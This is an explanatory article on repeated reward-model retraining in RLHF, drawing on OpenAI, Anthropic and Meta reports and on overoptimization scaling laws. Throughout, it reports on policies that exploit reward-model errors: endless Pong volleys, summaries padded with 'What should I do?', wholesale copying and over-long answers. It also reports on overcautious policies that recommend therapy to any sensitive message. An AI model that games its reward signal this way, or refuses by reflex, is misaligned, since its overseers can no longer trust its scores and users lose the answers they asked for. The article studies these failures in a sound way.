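# Repeated reward model updates in industry RLHF reports: what they show and what they leave out

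## What is a reward model, and why would it need refreshing?

A raw language model only continues text. Developers can turn it into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people two or more answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives any answer a score, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. In reinforcement learning, a policy maps each situation to an action. The language model is called the policy because it maps each prompt to an answer.

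Many developers train the reward model and policy more than once. They collect new comparisons that include answers from the latest policy, retrain the reward model on them, and train a new policy against the updated scores. The retraining step is a refresh, and the full cycle is a round. Anthropic described weekly updates of this kind in 2022, and other companies have since described their own rounds. Developers usually refresh the reward model because a policy trained against the same one for a long time starts to exploit its mistakes.

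### How comparisons become a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full training loop for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these comparisons, then trained the policy to score higher on it using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

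A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The number has no unit. It gets its meaning from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, and that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used to train game-playing agents and simulated robots on human choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

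$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73, meaning that 73 people in 100 are predicted to pick A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so absolute scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

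Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this works the same way as Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A reward difference of 1 equals about 174 points on the usual chess scale. They also allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

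Fitting the reward model works backwards from the choices. For each pair in which a person preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the same function as before. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to bring the average down. The loss touches only answers that people compared. It puts no direct constraint on the score of an answer unlike any of them.

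When the policy trains, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting point:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses a λ of 0.05 for models that summarize Reddit posts. At that setting, a summary loses one point of reward if the policy is $e^{20}$ times more likely to write it than π₀ was, which is enough to erase A's lead over B in the example. A summary of 40 tokens (words or fragments of words) reaches that factor if each token becomes about 1.65 times more likely. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence, the standard measure of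 how far a policy has moved. The smaller of the paper's two final policies ended at a divergence of 18, so its average penalty was 0.9 points.

### Why the scores fail as the policy improves

A reward model is reliable mainly on answers like those in its training data (on-distribution answers). The first comparisons come from a model that has had no reinforcement learning yet. Training then deliberately moves the policy away from that model, toward answers that score highly. Some of those high scores are deserved and some are errors, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described this as a distributional shift, because the reward model learns from the old policy's samples but must score the new policy's. An error that affects one ordinary answer in ten thousand barely changes measured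 accuracy, but it matters a great deal once the policy writes that kind of answer every time.

Stiennon and colleagues looked for such errors in reward models that were good by ordinary standards. On news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But when people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, that model scored the edit higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred the edit about 76% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary raised the smaller reward model's score in roughly two thirds of cases, even though the summaries were of posts from a forum where people told embarrassing stories and weren't asking for advice. A policy trained hard against that model would be rewarded for ending every summary with the question.

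They also measured the damage by training a range of policies against one reward model, from lightly to heavily, and having labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and with the heaviest training the two were negatively correlated.

Human labels are expensive, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to draw the whole curve without them. They let a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its score as the true preference signal, the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of those for testing, and fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. Each smaller model was a proxy,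 and the policy trained against the proxy's score alone. Since the gold model could grade any number of answers at little cost, the team could follow both scores through training. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Training past that peak is overoptimization: the reward model's scores no longer track what people prefer, or here what the gold model prefers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives the same idea a strict form, a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

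$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α governs the early gain and β how fast it erodes. A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. To take made-up values, a ratio α/β of 2 puts the peak at a KL divergence of about 7, and a ratio of 3 puts it at about 55, so a modestly better reward model buys a lot of room.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to answers moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where that is true. In similar experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

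Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, much as ending the run early would have done, though the team warned that this result could depend on their settings. A refresh acts on the curve itself by adding comparisons of the kinds of answers the policy now writes, so that their scores are again based on people's choices. Gao and colleagues recommended the practice, citing Anthropic's 2022 paper, and supported it with a calculation under simplifying assumptions, but they left the experiment to future work. Real labelers also sometimes pick an answer that only looks good, and fresh comparisons cannot fix that error. The set-up leaves it out because the gold model is right by definition.

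### What reports mean by iteration

Technical reports use words like "iterative" loosely, and these words can describe work that never updates the reward model. A refresh requires collecting new comparisons that include answers from a recent policy and retraining the reward model on them. Extra comparisons between the old policy's answers may well improve the reward model, but they add no data on the new kinds of answers the recent policy gives.

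Some developers train the policy directly on the new comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO keeps the ranking loss given above but replaces the reward score with a multiple of the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. This leaves no reward model to refresh. A company can run many rounds of DPO, each on comparisons from its newest model, but the gains are not evidence about refreshing a reward model. DPO can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for gold reward, and reports that the formula of Gao and colleagues fits there too. Some recipes combine the methods by having a reward model choose the better and worse of several sampled answers, then training on those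 pairs with DPO. For these recipes, it still matters whether the developer retrained the reward model.

Only retraining the reward model on recent answers counts as a refresh. Developers can also collect new prompts, or new samples from the current policy, and score them with an unchanged reward model. Ordinary PPO does this at every step. OpenAI's run for InstructGPT used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels and took every reward from the existing reward model. In repeated rejection sampling, the developer draws several answers to a prompt, trains on the one that the same reward model scores highest, and starts again. This adds no new human judgment, though it can look like a sequence of rounds because each pass produces fresh answers and the policy may well improve. Each pass can also move the policy farther from the answers people compared to train the reward model.

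### Retraining before Anthropic's 2022 paper

By that standard, the practice is older than its use on language models. Christiano and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second video clips of agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots. While the agent trained, people judged clips of its behavior and the reward model was continually refit to all the judgments so far, so it kept learning from the outputs of the policy being trained. In a control with the same number of labels, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. Agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless volleys. The labels in that control came from the game's own reward rather than from people, which made it a clean test because the results could be checked against the true score.

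Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, fine-tuning a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and compared online with offline data collection. In the offline runs, labelers compared only outputs from the original model, so the reward model was never trained on the trained policy's answers. In the online runs, the researchers kept sampling from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. The two methods performed about equally well at continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For summaries, with 60,000 labels on each side, labelers preferred the online policy. It won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These results are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues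 warned of considerable variation between training runs, and in the same table the online Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Those online models had also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 98% of the time on news. Labelers liked copied sentences because they are easy to check and usually true, and Ziegler and colleagues thought online collection had made the problem harder to catch in time. Retraining had kept the reward model close to the labelers' judgments, including their shortcut of favoring sentences that were easy to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that fully online collection was too hard to run. They proposed collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, and freezing it while the policy trains, then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

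Stiennon and colleagues also collected labels in batches, and trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels collected so far. The first learned from about 10,800 comparisons, none of which involved a policy trained against a reward model. For the last, roughly 14,700 of 64,700 comparisons, or 23%, included a summary from a PPO policy (summed from the paper's label counts). The reward model was therefore refreshed in the full sense, but on a minority of its data. The team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and it improved its settings and cleaned its data between generations, so a gain from one generation to the next does not isolate the effect of fresh comparisons. The overoptimization test described earlier used the third generation, which had already trained on about 2,600 comparisons with PPO summaries, all from a policy that had barely moved from its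 starting point (a KL divergence of 1.8). Under heavy training, the reward model's scores still diverged from human preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT's comparison and training steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons collected on the best current policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, which were trained only to imitate contractors' answers, and some came from PPO policies. InstructGPT is therefore a partial case of refreshing the reward model. "Some" might mean a twentieth of the data or a quarter, and it is unclear from this description how much PPO had changed those policies when labelers saw their answers.

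## What did Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 show?

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper presented repeated data collection as an option, while Anthropic did it on a regular schedule. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. For about five weeks, the company replaced both the policy and the reward model (which it calls a preference model) roughly once a week. It also ran a controlled comparison to check that the gains did not come simply from having more data.

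### Three batches of comparisons

Crowdworkers typed messages to a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked one. The chat continued from that reply, so a typical conversation gave about four comparisons. In helpfulness chats, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In harmlessness chats, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The team dropped any comparison in which the worker marked the weakest available preference.

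| Data set | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, keeping the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 |

The starting model was "context-distilled", which means Anthropic had trained it to answer as if sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant came before every chat. For the rejection-sampling set, a reward model trained on the base data chose which of the 16 answers to show. Only the online set contains answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so it is the only one that meets the definition of a refresh. Bai and colleagues call the base and rejection-sampling sets together the static data.

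### Why the team expected a fixed reward model to fail

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted win rates match people's choices. Among pairs where it predicts 73%, people should pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. When the team kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model matched the crowdworkers' choices less often as the threshold rose.

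Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the drop in accuracy. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, so even a perfect predictor would do little better than chance at choosing between them. New comparisons mainly address the shortage of data. The team still describes its reward models as progressively less calibrated at high scores, but the plot it cites, of accuracy against the gap between two scores, does not separate high-scoring pairs from low-scoring ones. Part of the drop would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model.

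A test that needed no new labels gave better evidence. The team split the static data into halves of about 70,000 comparisons each, by the published counts, and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to grade it. If an answer scored well because of a quirk in the first half of the data, the second reward model would probably not share that quirk. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples (answers the policy wrote during training). After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other one. In a test of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

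The figure of 150,000 depends on the set-up. The team capped answers at 32 tokens in these runs and at 128 in its others. It also used a very small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With λ at 0.001 and a KL divergence typically below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward, and the team thought it might be unnecessary. Stiennon and colleagues had used a λ fifty times larger.

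The test also cannot detect an error that both reward models share, so Bai and colleagues do not treat it as conclusive. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same models. If those workers liked a certain flaw, both reward models would reward it, and their scores would still agree. The scores could therefore have diverged from people's real preferences well before 150,000 samples.

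During much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The team explains this by considering a small change δ to the policy. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so it has no linear term and grows as δ². The reward does have a linear term, because the starting policy had not yet been optimized for reward. Reward therefore grows in proportion to δ, and so to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues later saw roughly the same linear relationship in their proxy scores, in experiments where the gold reward peaked and then fell. A developer who watches only the reward model's score therefore can't tell when the gold reward has started to fall.

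### How the weekly loop worked

Bai and colleagues called their remedy iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, then had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers. Because the policy had been trained to score highly, its answers should fall in the upper range of scores, where the reward model had seen little data. The team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones before each retraining.

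Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies from scratch each time, starting each policy from the context-distilled model, whereas "online" in machine learning usually means that one model keeps updating as data arrives. The fifth week's policy therefore inherited only the comparisons that earlier policies had helped to collect. If the fourth week's policy had learned to exploit a reward model error, the fifth could learn to do the same only if the new reward model still made that error.

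Anthropic describes the schedule as a "weekly cadence" in its summary of the paper. In the paper, Bai and colleagues write "roughly weekly", over about five weeks, which suggests around five rounds, though they do not list them. They report results for the final models and for the pooled online data, so readers cannot tell whether the third update helped as much as the first. If they collected data at an even rate, they gathered about 4,400 comparisons a week. The online share of the helpfulness data was smaller in the early weeks and reached 19% of 118,000 comparisons by the end. That is a little below the 23% share of PPO-related data in the training set for the last reward model of Stiennon and colleagues.

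RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, which would have left the new comparisons with little variety. To limit this, Anthropic deployed several policies to crowdworkers at once, using snapshots from different points within a training run and from different rounds. Workers could then compare answers from two policies side by side. Anthropic added their choices to the training data and also used them to see which policy people preferred.

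The online data also included human-edited replies, because during this phase workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork could edit one of the two model replies. When they did, the team replaced the comparison between the two model replies with one between the edited reply and its original, and counted the edited reply as better. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data.

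None of the new comparisons concerned harmlessness, although the team had seen its clearest case of overoptimization in that area. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while their helpfulness scores were well within range. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how they collected the data. Workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the chats became increasingly harmful, and the reward model's training data lacked examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Collecting more chats this way would not have supplied those examples. The team instead used a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which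 partly solved the problem, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

### Accuracy, win rates and Elo scores

The final reward model, trained on all the data, gave higher average scores to answers in the rejection-sampling set than to those in the base set, and the highest to those in the online set. The team took this as an early sign that the method was working. The reward model is not a neutral measure here, because the team had trained the online policies to score highly on earlier versions of it, which had learned from much of the same data.

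The same reward model matched crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the base test set, 70% on the rejection-sampling set and 67% on the online set. Bai and colleagues read the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart, and it made them optimistic that online training would beat rejection sampling in the long run. Answers getting closer in quality could explain the entire decline. For a calibrated reward model, an accuracy of 74% corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.05 points between the two answers' scores, and 67% to a gap of about 0.7. But these figures do not show that updating the reward model improved it. That would require the accuracy of a reward model trained only on the static data and tested on the same online comparisons, which the section on online training does not give.

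Adding more data could hardly have made much difference by itself. The team fitted a formula in which accuracy on helpfulness data rises by 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, adding 22,000 comparisons of the same kind to the existing 96,000 would raise accuracy by well under one percentage point. So if the online data helped, it was because it contained different answers.

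Bai and colleagues measured the policies by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once. Both models replied at every turn, and the model whose reply the crowdworker preferred got a win. The team then found the Elo scores that made the observed wins most likely. Elo scores and reward scores use the same formula to convert score differences into win rates, but in different units. A difference of one reward point equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), or a win rate of 73%. A gap of 50 Elo points is small, corresponding to a win rate of 57%.

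The team discarded comparisons in which workers were unsure, which makes the Elo gaps between models somewhat larger. If one model wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30, and the worker can't decide in the other 20, leaving out the undecided cases gives a win rate of 62.5%, or a gap of 89 Elo points. Counting each undecided case as half a win gives 60%, or 70 points.

On this scale, crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to the RLHF models trained on static data. Bai and colleagues point out two flaws in that comparison. The online model had about 20% more data and better training settings. Its PPO training made four passes over each batch of samples instead of one, and its reward model could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

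### Why predicted and measured Elo disagreed

According to crowdworkers, the policies improved a good deal during training, but the final reward model, which was trained on all the online data, predicted much larger gains. If its scores had been accurate for the new policies, multiplying them by 174 would have given the Elo scores that crowdworkers produced.

Bai and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that the reward model scores the policy in a different kind of conversation from the one people judge it in. During training, the policy writes only the last reply in a conversation that other models have written, whereas in the crowdworker test the two competing models write every reply.

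Elo scores also assume that preferences line up in a single order. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, then on this scale A must beat C by 4, a 98% win rate, though the team would expect the real gap to be smaller. Some preferences in the team's own data don't line up. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness to replies by professional writers 56% of the time, but preferred the model trained only for helpfulness to those replies just 51% of the time. Yet the helpfulness-only models won when crowdworkers compared models for helpfulness alone. The team attributes this to the writers' prompts differing from the usual conversations.

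The third cause is overoptimization itself.

To separate these causes, the team computed Elo scores for each snapshot in four ways:

1. They took the score the reward model gave during training, on held-out prompts, and converted it to Elo.
2. They took the average score the same reward model gave to the actual crowdworker conversations.
3. They let the reward model pick the winner of each crowdworker comparison, and computed Elo from those picks.
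4. They used the crowdworkers' own picks.

The large drop from the first measure to the second is the effect of the different conversations. Bai and colleagues conclude that it explains a significant part of the mismatch, though they give no percentage. The second and third measures barely differed, so using the size of the scores instead of just their order did little harm. The remaining gap, between the third and fourth measures, is disagreement between the reward model and people about the same replies. This is the overoptimization that a refresh is supposed to reduce, and some of it was still there after about five weeks of refreshing. The team does not report the same analysis for a reward model without online data, so it is unknown whether the gap had shrunk.

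The final reward model typically scored the policies' replies higher than those of professional writers, but crowdworkers only slightly preferred the policies' replies. Bai and colleagues suspect that the difference in scores is largely due to policies overfitting to the reward model.

Some of the errors came from the crowdworkers, who often preferred replies containing broken web addresses even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Weekly updates would pass that preference on to each new reward model. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in a sample of about 320, which the team suspected was unrepresentative.

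### The controlled comparison

To control for the extra data and better settings, the team trained two more 52-billion-parameter policies, for helpfulness only, with identical settings but different reward models. The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the base data, and the other on the same number, split evenly among base, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model used all three sources. Bai and colleagues conclude that this "demonstrates that online training works".

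Some later papers treat the effectiveness of repeated retraining as more or less settled. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites Anthropic's work alongside that of Stiennon and colleagues and calls the method effective, though expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) discusses it under the heading "RLHF benefits from online (iterative) learning". *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is more cautious about the evidence and notes that the literature had no systematic study of overoptimization across repeated rounds.

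The controlled run rules out data volume and training settings as the whole explanation, but it isn't enough to establish that online training works, because the two runs differed in more than the presence of online data. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involved no RLHF policy. Picking the best of 16 answers shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most about 2.8 (the natural logarithm of 16), so these were still answers that the starting model wrote fairly readily. They were nevertheless better than the answers in the base set, and a reward model might have learned enough from them to account for much of the gain. A third run with 44,000 comparisons from the base and rejection-sampling sets alone would have separated the two effects. Without it, the experiment shows that comparisons between better answers train a better policy, but not how much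 the policies' own answers added.

The prompts also differed. Each run used reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons, plus some that a model had generated. The policy trained on the mixture therefore practiced on later conversations, many of which contained earlier replies from better models. Each side of the comparison was also a single training run, and Ziegler and colleagues had found considerable variation between runs with the same settings. Still, a clear preference across several snapshots is less likely to be due to luck than one narrow win.

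Bai and colleagues also warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that the quality of the work probably improved, which complicates any judgment of online training. Matching the number of comparisons does not solve this problem, because the base set dates from the beginning of the project and the online set from the end. Better labels alone could have produced part of the gain. The team mentions one effect that might have worked in the opposite direction. It discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have drifted toward more esoteric conversations.

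Workers' expectations may also have shifted. When the team remeasured its context-distilled models for this paper, their Elo scores were closer together than in an earlier study. The main difference was a change in the sampling method, but Bai and colleagues also consider that workers had by then spent most of their time with better, RLHF-trained models. If workers' tastes had changed, the later comparisons would reflect the tastes of the people who later judged the two policies. A reward model trained on those comparisons would then have had an advantage regardless of which model wrote the answers.

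## What did Meta report from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 rounds?

A year after Anthropic described its weekly updates, Meta reported a similar process on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, from its Llama 2 language models. Annotators compared answers in 14 weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta saw no sign that its reward models had drifted from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

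### Fourteen weekly batches

Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers and picked one. The pairs were more diverse because the answers came from two variants of the model and were sampled at varying temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary). Annotators also rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

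Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately. For safety, annotators tried to provoke an unsafe response and then picked the safer of two responses. This should have avoided part of the problem Anthropic had when its workers picked the more harmful response.

The first weekly batch held 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth held 249,356, more than Anthropic's whole collection of about 162,000. The total was 1,418,091. The batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators, who also worked faster with practice. The first seven batches supplied 20% of the comparisons, and the last three supplied 45%.

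Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a newer version of the chat model. They therefore thought it important to gather comparisons on the latest versions before each new round of tuning, which is a full refresh. They did not break the batches down by which model wrote the answers, so readers cannot calculate what share came from policies already trained against a reward model.

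### Two reward models and their accuracy

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is helpful but unsafe, so a single score would have to favor one goal over the other. Each reward model began as a copy of a chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single score. Touvron and colleagues used this method to give the reward model the same knowledge as the chat model, since otherwise it might reward invented facts that it couldn't detect.

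Meta used public data sets, including Anthropic's, to train the first Llama 2 reward models before its own comparisons had arrived. It kept the public data in the mixture for all later reward models, although their purpose was to score Llama 2-Chat's answers and not those of other models. The public data did no measurable harm, and the team thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

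For training, Meta added a margin m to the usual ranking loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin m depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winning answer. In the larger of the two settings Meta tried, m is 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". A clear winner must then score 3 points above the loser to get the same loss as an undecided pair with equal scores. Average accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9% with the larger margin and to 63.0% with the smaller one.

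The team held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The final reward models agreed with the annotators on the pooled test sets as follows.

| Strength of the annotator's preference | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness data | Safety reward model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
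| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's helpfulness reward model had an overall accuracy of 63.2%, lower than Anthropic's 67% to 74%, but Meta's test sets include the weakest preferences, which Anthropic had dropped. On Anthropic's own helpfulness data, Meta's model reached 72.0%. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 matched the annotators 58.6% of the time when asked to choose the better of two answers, and a public reward model from the Open Assistant project matched them 53.8% of the time.

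The safety figure combines two very different results. In 18% of the safety comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe, and the reward model picked it 94.3% of the time. In the other 82%, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and accuracy was between 57% and 60%. The safety reward model was good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but not much better than chance at ranking two safe answers.

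Touvron and colleagues also plotted accuracy as they added each week's comparisons to the training data. It kept rising, which they took as a sign that more annotation would help further. The plot doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more comparisons and how much from having newer ones. A more direct test would have compared the reward model from, say, week eight with one trained on comparisons up to week eleven, measuring how often each matched annotators on the answers in week twelve. Meta could have done this because it set aside held-out comparisons from each batch, but it published only the pooled results, which would not show whether a reward model became less accurate on newer answers.

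Accuracy on each batch by itself would also have been hard to interpret, because the comparisons became harder over time. The share that annotators marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply as the answers improved and became harder to tell apart. Meta also had annotators start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Even a fully up-to-date reward model would probably have scored lower on the last batch than on the first.

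### Rejection sampling first, PPO last

Meta called its five policy versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It collected comparisons weekly, in 14 batches, but a new policy appeared only about once every three batches on average. The team does not list which batches went into each version.

For each new version, Meta sampled answers from the most recent model and selected among them with the best reward model available at the time. It restarted fine-tuning from the base model each time, so the previous version influenced the new one only through its sampled answers. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller chat models on them.

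Each version also needed new sampling settings, because RLHF narrows the range of answers that rejection sampling has to choose from. Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature for an RLHF version was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers. They concluded that a developer with a fixed computing budget should readjust the temperature as the rounds go on.

Up to V4, Meta used rejection sampling alone. After that, it ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling, then sampled again. Rejection sampling explores widely by drawing many answers to each prompt from a policy that stays fixed during the pass. PPO generates one answer per prompt and updates the policy after each batch.

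The PPO reward combined the safety and helpfulness reward models, which each scored answers from 0 to 1. An answer received its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety risk or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received its helpfulness score. In the safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. Meta converted the chosen score back to an unbounded one, rescaled the scores to a common mean and spread, and subtracted the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For the two larger models the penalty weight was 0.005, so a KL divergence of 100 would lower the reward by half a standard deviation.

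Meta's runs were short, at 200 to 400 iterations with a batch size of 512, and it used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. That comes to between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model and, if every batch was new, roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers. The scores in Anthropic's split-data test began to separate within that range of answers, although that test used much shorter answers and far fewer comparisons.

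### How V3 lost its rhymes

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on answers chosen from samples written by the previous version. The team noticed from reading V3's output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Overall results were still improving, and after V3, Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety.

Touvron and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting and leave its cause to future research. Rejection sampling may be part of the explanation. Suppose a version of the model rhymes properly in 20% of its answers to requests for a poem, and Meta samples ten answers per request. There is an 89% chance that at least one answer rhymes and the reward model can choose it. If the next version rhymes only 2% of the time, the chance drops to 18%. The reward model can only select from answers the policy wrote,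 so a skill that becomes rare in one version can nearly vanish from the next version's training data, and updating the reward model alone doesn't prevent this.

The reward model could also have been the cause. If rhyme added little to its scores, rhyming poems would not have been selected even when they were among the samples.

From V4 on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, including those used for V1 and V2. The team reports that this brought considerable improvements and fixed the earlier problems, but gives no figures. The fix is consistent with rhyming poems having become scarce among the samples. It doesn't rule out a fault in the reward model, because the team does not say whether the newest reward model rescored the old samples or they kept their rankings from older reward models.

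Meta made other changes at about the same time. After V3 it also applied Ghost Attention, a technique that trains the model to keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. So a gain between V3 and V4 can't be credited to the sample pool alone, and even less to the reward model update.

### How Meta chose and checked its versions

At each iteration, the Llama 2 team trained several candidate models. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, the team first compared them using scores from the latest reward models and had people evaluate the major versions later. The reward model was therefore both the training target and the first measure of the result. Touvron and colleagues cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and used several checks against this problem.

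In one check, three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta compared their ratings with the reward model's scores. Average scores rose with the ratings, and Meta judged the reward models well calibrated overall. In another check, Meta scored the policies with a more general reward model trained only on varied public data sets. If Meta's own reward models were diverging from human preferences, their scores would keep rising while the open-data model's scores did not.

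Meta also kept collecting answers from the previous version while annotators produced the next batch. Each comparison of an old version's answer with a new version's then counted as a vote on whether the new version was better. Anthropic had done much the same. These votes would be the best measure of progress because they are human judgments on new prompts, but Meta doesn't publish the win rates.

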